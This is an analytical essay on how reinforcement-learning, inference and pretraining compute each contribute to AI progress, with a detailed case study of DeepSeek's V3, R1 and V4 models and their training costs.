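Training a model to reason for the first time is different from using more compute for the same kind of training. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* assesses the effect of more compute mainly from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both show accuracy on AIME, a math olympiad qualifier. Accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% over a 100-fold increase in inference compute, and from about 33% to 66% over a 100-fold increase in RL compute.

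The RL slope is roughly half the inference slope, so RL compute has to grow by twice as many factors of ten to produce the same improvement. For example, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute is worth about as much as a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

A later OpenAI chart shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute increased 10,000-fold, from the start of o1's training to the end of o3's. This fits the rule. o3 also used about ten times as much RL compute as o1 and needed about a third as many tokens for the same score, which fits too. Ord also observes that GPT-5 needs about a third as many tokens as o3, as one would expect if OpenAI had increased RL compute tenfold again. But OpenAI hasn't said how much RL compute GPT-5 used, so this comparison can't test the rule.

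Ord cites earlier work estimating that a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute is worth about as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. By the square-root rule, matching that gain with RL would take a 1,000,000-fold increase in RL compute. He thinks RL scales so poorly because it provides very little information. In pretraining, a model learns from every token, whereas in RL it may write thousands of tokens and learn only whether the final answer was right. He estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

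RL nevertheless brought large gains for little extra compute at first, because developers had been using so little of it. By Ord's estimates, each tenfold increase in RL compute improves a model about as much as multiplying its pretraining compute by 2.15. The table shows how three such increases would look to an outsider who sees only total training compute, if the developer's methods stayed the same.

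| RL compute as a share of pretraining | Growth in total training compute | Compute's apparent share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 10% | 1.09× | 11% |
| From 10% to 100% | 1.8× | 78% |
| From 100% to 1,000% | 5.5× | 222% |

The method and the improvement are the same in every row, but almost all of the gain looks algorithmic in the first row, while the developer appears to have become less efficient in the last. Some of the rapid algorithmic progress that researchers measured in 2024 and 2025 could therefore have been growth in a type of compute that was still too small to affect the total.

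If xAI's chart is right, Grok 4 was already at the end of the second row. Ord expected in late 2025 that the other leading developers would soon get there, and that one or two more jumps would exhaust the easy gains. Epoch AI agreed that the pace couldn't last. It cited an estimate that developers could increase reasoning post-training tenfold every four months, and expected growth at that rate to reach the limits of the total compute budget within about a year.

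### Disputes about the exchange rate

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the gains from RL come largely through longer answers but doubts the figure of 10,000. That figure rests on slopes read from a few points on a company's charts. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently when it was a small part of the budget, so its early curves may be a poor guide to what later methods can do.

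Epoch had written a few months earlier that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. By Ord's rates, tripling RL compute is worth only 1.4 times the pretraining compute. With roughly ten times the RL compute of o1, o3 had a capability score 0.23 higher, equivalent to about 3.9 times the training compute. That falls between the 2.15 times predicted by Ord's rates and the at least 10 times implied by Epoch's remark. This is a crude check, because o3 may also have had a better base model or better training problems.

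More systematic evidence comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to compare RL methods, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. The model practised on about 52,000 mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each, and they tested it on 1,000 problems they had held back. They fitted the results with

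R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the fraction of attempts that succeed after RL compute C, and R₀ is the fraction at the start. A is the ceiling that the method approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply it improves.

When fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the largest run, the formula closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours.

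Methods differed in both efficiency and ceiling. A system that kept chips busy while the model was generating its attempts reached about the same ceiling with less compute. Calculating the model's final layer with 32-bit numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by removing small mismatches between the software that generated the attempts and the software that trained the model on them.

A higher ceiling can't be expressed as a finite compute-equivalent gain, because no amount of RL compute will bring a method to 0.55 if it can never exceed 0.52. But the ceilings differed much less when Khatri and colleagues started from their best combined recipe, ScaleRL, and reversed one choice at a time. Most versions reached similar ceilings and differed mainly in efficiency. For instance, going back to an older loss function lowered the efficiency parameter B from 2.01 to 1.77, so getting from half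 of the possible gain to 90% of it takes 3.5 times the compute instead of 3.0 times.

The three types of compute also affected one another. A larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of its RL compute, so pretraining affects how much a model gains from RL. Letting the models write up to about 32,000 tokens, instead of 14,000, slowed improvement at first but raised the ceiling on performance. An RL curve measured with short answers will therefore understate the gains from combining more RL with longer answers.

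Epoch cites this study as evidence that Ord's rate isn't fixed, since ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as that of a widely used older method. With B near 2, moving from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only four times the compute. This is far below 10,000, but the two figures measure different things. Khatri and colleagues excluded the earliest part of each run from their fits, trained on a single set of problems and used much smaller runs than OpenAI, whose curves cover several factors of ten and two generations of models. The study shows that methods can considerably change the return to RL compute, but it doesn't establish what that return is at the frontier.

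### Does the cost of long answers last?

A developer pays for training once, but for inference every time someone uses the model. Answers that are 30 times as long cost about 30 times as much to serve. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models, and that benchmark scores therefore give a distorted picture of how much performance a dollar buys.

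The cost of a given level of capability falls quickly, however. Epoch gives the example of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each of its tokens cost nearly three times as much, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. Epoch roughly estimates that costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold a year. It attributes this to smaller models that imitate larger ones, more concise reasoning, better serving software and cheaper chips.

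This is catch-up progress, which is compatible with Ord's claim about the frontier. The first model to do something may need many tokens, and a year later another may do it cheaply while the best models use as many tokens as ever on harder problems. Epoch also warns that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, which could make costs appear to fall faster than they do.

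Part of the growth in tokens may reflect bigger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes comparing what a model costs with what a person would cost for the same task. Suppose a model does an hour's worth of human work for $5 instead of $100, and its successor does four hours' worth for $20 instead of $400. The successor uses four times the compute, but both models cost 5% as much as a person. The essay reserves the term "inference scaling" for gains that require spending a higher percentage of the human cost. It suggests that most progress in 2025 probably came without such an increase, though its charts use invented data.

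Ord has described the same test. If the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete triples each year and the cost of completing them also triples, the agents' cost relative to people stays constant. Whether costs have grown faster than task length is an empirical question. The objection matters less for his analysis of Claude, because the questions stayed the same and only the answers grew longer.

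### The same model with different software

Capability can also change without any change to the model or its training. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with an adapter that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

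The same model produced both scores, so training compute can't explain any of the 37-point difference. A study that used the higher score would add the whole difference to the algorithmic residual, while one that used the standard harness for every model would leave it out. The foundation treats the standard-harness score as the like-for-like figure. The two scores alone don't show whether the adapter also led the model to use more tokens. If it did, part of the difference would come from inference compute.

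When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best verified score was 0.5%. The rise from there to 62.7% is much larger than the adapter's effect in percentage points, but slightly smaller in log-odds (5.8 against 6.4). The log-odds comparison depends on tiny differences near the top of the scale. If the score with the adapter had been 99.5%, the adapter's effect would be only 4.8.

Testing the adapter with an older model would also be useful, because Astra may be unusually good at using it, especially if OpenAI trained Astra with similar features. In that case, the gain would come partly from the training and partly from the software, just as reasoning training and long answers produce gains together.

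### Compute-led and method-led readings

GPT-4.5 supports the view that compute drove these gains, since it improved on GPT-4 by about as much as expected from its larger pretraining run. With the reasoning models, the growth in compute shifted first to RL, where compute rose tenfold from o1 to o3, and then to inference. These models also depended on earlier scaling. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho suggests that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, even if someone had thought of it. He also sees some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5, in which case GPT-4.5's pretraining contributed to o3 but isn't counted in o3's training compute.

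The case for crediting better methods is that developers could have bought more RL and inference compute before 2024 but had little reason to until they found a way to make it useful. On the benchmarks Epoch studied, that discovery improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have, while adding less than 20% to the training compute used. GPT-5 then surpassed GPT-4.5 with a smaller final training run, and according to Khatri and colleagues, the choice of RL method affects how far a model can improve as well as how fast.

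The new training method seems to explain the gain from GPT-4o to o1 better than compute does, because reasoning training was new and training compute hardly changed. Compute is the more plausible explanation for the gain from o1 to o3, because OpenAI already had the basic method and used ten times as much RL compute. It isn't clear how much of GPT-5's advantage came from still more RL compute and how much from better training problems or a better base model.

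Settling the question for later models would require compute figures that developers mostly keep private. Epoch AI's table of large models, which goes up to mid-2025, has no numerical estimate of training compute for o1, o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Inferring compute from benchmark scores doesn't work for reasoning models, since their scores also depend on the length of their reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published the training compute of their leading 2026 models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, either in total or by stage. The main estimate Ho could find for the growth of post-training efficiency was an informal one from Anthropic of threefold a year, given without explanation.

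Without these figures, outsiders can't check Epoch's prediction that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, or narrow the earlier estimate that algorithms contribute between a quarter and two-thirds of the index's yearly gain. The cost of inference is easier to follow because prices and token counts are public for many models, but prices include a profit margin, and outsiders can't determine a model's size from its price.

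Companies could produce much better estimates with data they already have. As Ord notes, people inside a leading developer could easily compare a reasoning model with its actual base model at equal numbers of tokens. They could also test the base model with 30 times as many tokens. Repeating both tests on versions saved at different points in RL training would separate the effect of more RL from everything else that changes between public releases.

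## DeepSeek's low-cost models: can algorithms replace compute?

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's o1. A month earlier, it had reported that training the underlying model, DeepSeek-V3, cost less than $6 million. Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% after R1's release. The popular conclusion that a developer with little compute had matched the frontier through better methods rests on the doubtful assumptions that DeepSeek had little compute and that its models were at the frontier.

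### What V3 took to train

DeepSeek gives the figures in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). With the 37 billion parameters (of 671 billion) that V3 uses for each token and its 14.8 trillion training tokens, training compute comes to about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia could sell in China until October 2023. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total is $5.576 million. This figure covers only the final training, and DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data.

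The next table compares V3 with other models, using compute estimates and capability scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 130.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 129.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133.1 |
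| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 139.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 137.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |

Epoch labels its compute figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 "speculative", which means they could be wrong by a factor of 30. Its current figure for GPT-4.5 is about six times the one in its mid-2025 table.

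V3 scored four points higher than Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time, with less than a tenth of the compute. But three months before V3 came out, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B had already matched Llama's score with about a fifth of the compute Llama used. V3 scored 3.7 points higher than Qwen2.5-72B with 2.4 times less compute, a clear but much smaller improvement.

### Where the savings came from

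Most of V3's parameters are in mixture-of-experts layers. In an ordinary transformer, every token passes through the whole of each layer. In each of V3's mixture-of-experts layers, a small routing function scores 256 sub-networks, called experts, and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. A shared expert also processes every token. Using all 671 billion parameters for each token would take 18 times as many operations.

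If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the rest learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Earlier designs prevented this by adding a penalty for imbalance to the training loss, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on adjusting the routing scores after each training step, slightly lowering those of overloaded experts and raising those of underused ones. These adjustments affect which experts are chosen, but not how much weight the model gives to each chosen expert's output.

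Llama 3.1 405B uses all its parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. The two models trained on about the same number of tokens, so nearly all of the difference in their training compute comes from the number of active parameters. But V3 also had newer data and training methods, so this doesn't show that mixture-of-experts alone made it 11 times as efficient to train. With the earlier estimates of its benefit ranging from 2× to 20×, mixture-of-experts could explain nearly all of V3's efficiency or only a small part.

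DeepSeek's other well-known techniques hardly change the number of training operations. Multi-head latent attention, for example, saves memory when the model is answering, which makes long answers cheaper to produce. For each earlier token, V3 stores one short compressed vector and a small record of the token's position, instead of a separate record for each attention head. It then reconstructs what each head needs from this stored data.

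Training in 8-bit arithmetic saves time, but the rounding errors can spoil the model. DeepSeek gave each small group of values its own scale, so that one very large value would not ruin the precision of all the others. It also copied running sums to 32-bit registers at short intervals, because the H800 keeps only about 14 bits when it adds up 8-bit products. It kept the most sensitive parts, including attention and the router, in higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss from 16-bit training.

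V3's experts are spread over several machines, and moving data between them took about as long as the computation. Chips that did the two in turn would have been idle about half the time. DeepSeek wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that feeds batches into the chain of chips from both ends, and each chip computes on one batch while data for another is in transit. The company also limited each token to experts on at most four machines. It reports that almost all of the communication then took place during computation.

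Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the total chip time used for pretraining gives about 340 trillion operations per second per chip, or about 35% of the H800's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. That is ordinary for a large training run, so 8-bit training and DualPipe seem mainly to have made up for the slow links between chips and the extra communication that experts require. At the same speed and price, Llama's training would have cost about $62 million, so the gap in cost between the two models comes almost entirely from the number of operations.

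### How DeepSeek made R1

R1 starts from V3's pretrained base model. DeepSeek first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples from people. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the reward had two parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning in the required format. The method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with one another:

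advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, and correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their advantage. Many older methods train a second network to predict how good an answer will be. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the compute needed for that network.

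R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek alternated between examples and reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes four stages:

1. Fine-tuning on a small set of worked examples.
2. Reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards for accuracy, format and keeping to one language.
3. Fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, which combined the model's own best answers with material on other subjects.
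4. Further reinforcement learning on all kinds of task, with extra rewards for being helpful and safe.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports about 198 hours of training for R1-Zero and 80 hours for R1, both on 512 H800 GPUs, plus 5,000 GPU-hours to create fine-tuning data. That is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. This is about 5% of what V3 took, but R1 would not exist without V3, and including V3 brings the cost of the final runs to about $5.9 million. That total excludes DeepSeek's earlier trials on a 30-billion-parameter model.

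R1 scored 6.7 points higher than V3 on Epoch's index. As with OpenAI's first reasoning models, part of that gain comes from writing much longer answers, and the training figures don't include the compute used to write them.

### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Dario Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that V3 was about what anyone should have expected. Amodei guessed that better methods cut the cost of training a given model roughly fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before the essay, so an equally good model should by then have cost three to four times less. He also judged V3 to be worse than the leading US models, by about as much as a twofold difference in compute would explain. Together, these two factors would put a cost about eight times lower on trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, so he considered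 V3's $5.6 million on trend at best.

The factor of two is the weak point in Amodei's argument, because on Epoch's index V3 scored three points higher than the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and only one point lower than the October 2024 version. Without that factor, V3 was cheaper than a fourfold trend predicts. Amodei anticipates this objection by saying that Claude remained much better at real-world coding, which an average over benchmarks can easily miss. But he runs a competing company and was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and outsiders can't check his figures for Claude.

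The assumed rate of efficiency growth matters just as much. Amodei describes V3 as close to US models that were 7 to 10 months older. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, the expected saving over that time is 3.8- to 6.8-fold, and V3 looks roughly normal even without any adjustment for quality. Amodei's argument is about whether DeepSeek was unusually good at replacing compute with better methods, but even a model exactly on trend shows some of this replacement, because the trend consists of it.

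Mertens and colleagues provide only weak statistical evidence on this question. In their regression, DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers do, the lowest figure for any of the ten major developers. The underlying coefficient is 0.282 with a standard error of 0.224, which corresponds to a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 8 times, so DeepSeek might have no advantage. The estimate may also be too low, since the study's compute figure for V3 is about what one gets by treating all of its parameters as active, which would overstate its compute 18-fold. DeepSeek's ranking also changes with the sample. It comes out half as efficient as Meta across all models, but seven times as efficient among the major developers' larger models.

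### Chips, staff and earlier experiments

Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion, though he wasn't certain they were true. He guessed that this was within a factor of two or three of what the major US companies had. If both are right, V3's training used about 4% of DeepSeek's chips for two months, and DeepSeek was not especially short of compute by the standards of early 2025.

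The $5.6 million can fairly be compared with the cost of another company's final training run, since both exclude experiments and salaries, but not with the billions that US companies spend in total. OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax used between 10% and 23% of their research and development compute for final runs. If V3's final run accounted for a similar share at DeepSeek, its research and development compute would have cost about $24 million to $56 million, excluding salaries. This is only an illustration, since DeepSeek's share may have been different.

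Compute helped DeepSeek develop the methods that later saved compute, and the V3 report describes some of the experiments. To test 8-bit training, DeepSeek trained a model about the size of its earlier DeepSeek-V2 on roughly a trillion tokens and compared it with a 16-bit version. V2 uses 21 billion parameters per token, so testing this one technique took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP across the two runs, nearly 8% of V3's own training compute. DeepSeek had also tried out latent attention and its version of mixture-of-experts in V2 before relying on them in V3.

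### Learning from other models' outputs

V3 may also have gained some of its ability by learning from the outputs of other companies' models, as reports suggested when R1 came out. Amodei took no position on these reports and accepted DeepSeek's account for the sake of argument. If V3 did learn from a much larger model, its 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would understate the compute behind its abilities, as with any distilled model. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters but not their training data, so outsiders can't check this by inspecting them. As Amodei points out, they can't verify the number of training tokens either.

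DeepSeek does report one case of distillation, in which it transferred reasoning ability to V3 from an early model in its own R1 series during post-training. The 5,000 GPU-hours listed for V3's post-training can hardly include training that earlier model. If training it took about as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero and R1 later did, counting them would raise V3's total by around 5%, too little to change the comparison with Llama.

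Distillation from outside models is a less likely explanation for R1-Zero's gains, because its accuracy kept improving during reinforcement learning, where the rewards came from simple rules rather than another model. V3's pretraining text may have included reasoning written by other models, which would have given R1-Zero a better starting point, but the improvement during reinforcement learning didn't require a teacher model.

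### From V3.2 to V4

DeepSeek kept improving its models in 2025 with little additional training compute. By Epoch's estimates, V3.2 used 27% more than V3 and scored 13.3 points higher. At 4.5 points per doubling, the extra compute would account for only 1.6 points. The remaining gain includes the effects of better data, better reinforcement learning and longer answers. Epoch's estimates appear to include reinforcement learning compute, since its figure for R1 is higher than its figure for V3. If so, everything DeepSeek added after V3, including further pretraining, took about a quarter as much compute as V3, and reinforcement learning was still a modest part of the total.

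*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists only one change to the architecture, sparse attention. A small component that needs little compute scores all the earlier tokens, and the model then attends only to those with the highest scores. DeepSeek added this to an existing model by continuing its training, instead of training a new one from scratch.

DeepSeek did use more compute for V4, released in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a Pro model with 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, trained on 33 trillion tokens. That works out to 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pretraining compute, almost three times as much as V3, or about 2.2 times more each year. Compute for the largest US training runs has been doubling about twice as often. V4-Pro's pretraining still took less than half the compute that Epoch estimates for GPT-4, a 2023 model.

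Epoch gives the same 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4-Pro, so its figure covers pretraining only. Post-training had become more elaborate by then. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, coding and software tool use. It then trained a single model to imitate them by having it write answers and adjusting it towards what the specialists would have written. Judging V4's efficiency by its pretraining compute leaves out all of the specialists' reinforcement learning.

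DeepSeek writes that attention limits how far longer reasoning can go, because the computation it requires in a standard transformer grows with the square of the text's length. V4 compresses the stored record of earlier text, and some of its layers also select only the most relevant parts of that record. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations as V3.2 to produce a token and 10% as much memory for earlier text. These savings reduce inference compute per token, and a developer can use them to generate longer answers.

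### How far behind are open models?

DeepSeek says V4-Pro is about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning and also trails Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in knowledge. Epoch found a similar lag for open models in general, whose parameters anyone can download. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch took the best open model and found the last date when the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, compared with three months between January 2023 and October 2025. If the open model must score strictly higher than the earlier leader, the lag rises to six months. V4-Pro had no score in Epoch's data, so these figures describe competing open models more than DeepSeek's.

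The true lag is probably longer. Epoch says that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more to public ones, and that closed companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, though it adds that private tests may exaggerate the gap if the services running the open models degrade their quality. The lag also differs between skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities.

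Benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to commercial value. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the open models of mid-2026 can handle many of the coding tasks that earn closed-model companies their revenue. This is the analysts' judgement, but it fits with Amodei's view that V3 looked closer to Claude on tests than in use.

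### Catching up and leading

DeepSeek's record is good evidence that catch-up progress can be fast. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4, while R1 arrived four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model. As a follower, DeepSeek could start from OpenAI's discovery that reinforcement learning on reasoning was worth scaling up, even if it had to work out the details itself.

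V3.2 came out four months after GPT-5 and, by Epoch's figures, scored 3.5 points lower with about a sixteenth of the training compute. Allowing for the lower score, it was about nine times as efficient. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, four months of progress would account for a factor of 2.2, leaving a factor of about four unexplained. That could be due to better methods than OpenAI's, distillation, tuning to benchmarks or an error in the estimate of GPT-5's compute.

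None of this shows that a developer with less compute can lead. R1 scored 139.9 when it came out, but o1 had already scored 142.8, and V3.2 scored seven points less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out two weeks earlier. People also study DeepSeek because it did well, and pay much less attention to developers that had similar resources and fell further behind. Companies with more chips can also use DeepSeek's published methods. Amodei expected US companies to adopt whatever was new in them and use the savings to train better models for the same money.

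V4 offers a more direct comparison, because DeepSeek trained the smaller V4-Flash with much the same methods as V4-Pro and almost as many tokens, but about a quarter of the compute. DeepSeek reports that Flash gets similar results to Pro on reasoning tasks when it can use more tokens to think, but that it knows less and does worse on the hardest multi-step tasks. More inference compute made up for less training compute in some kinds of work, but DeepSeek still needed the larger model for other kinds.
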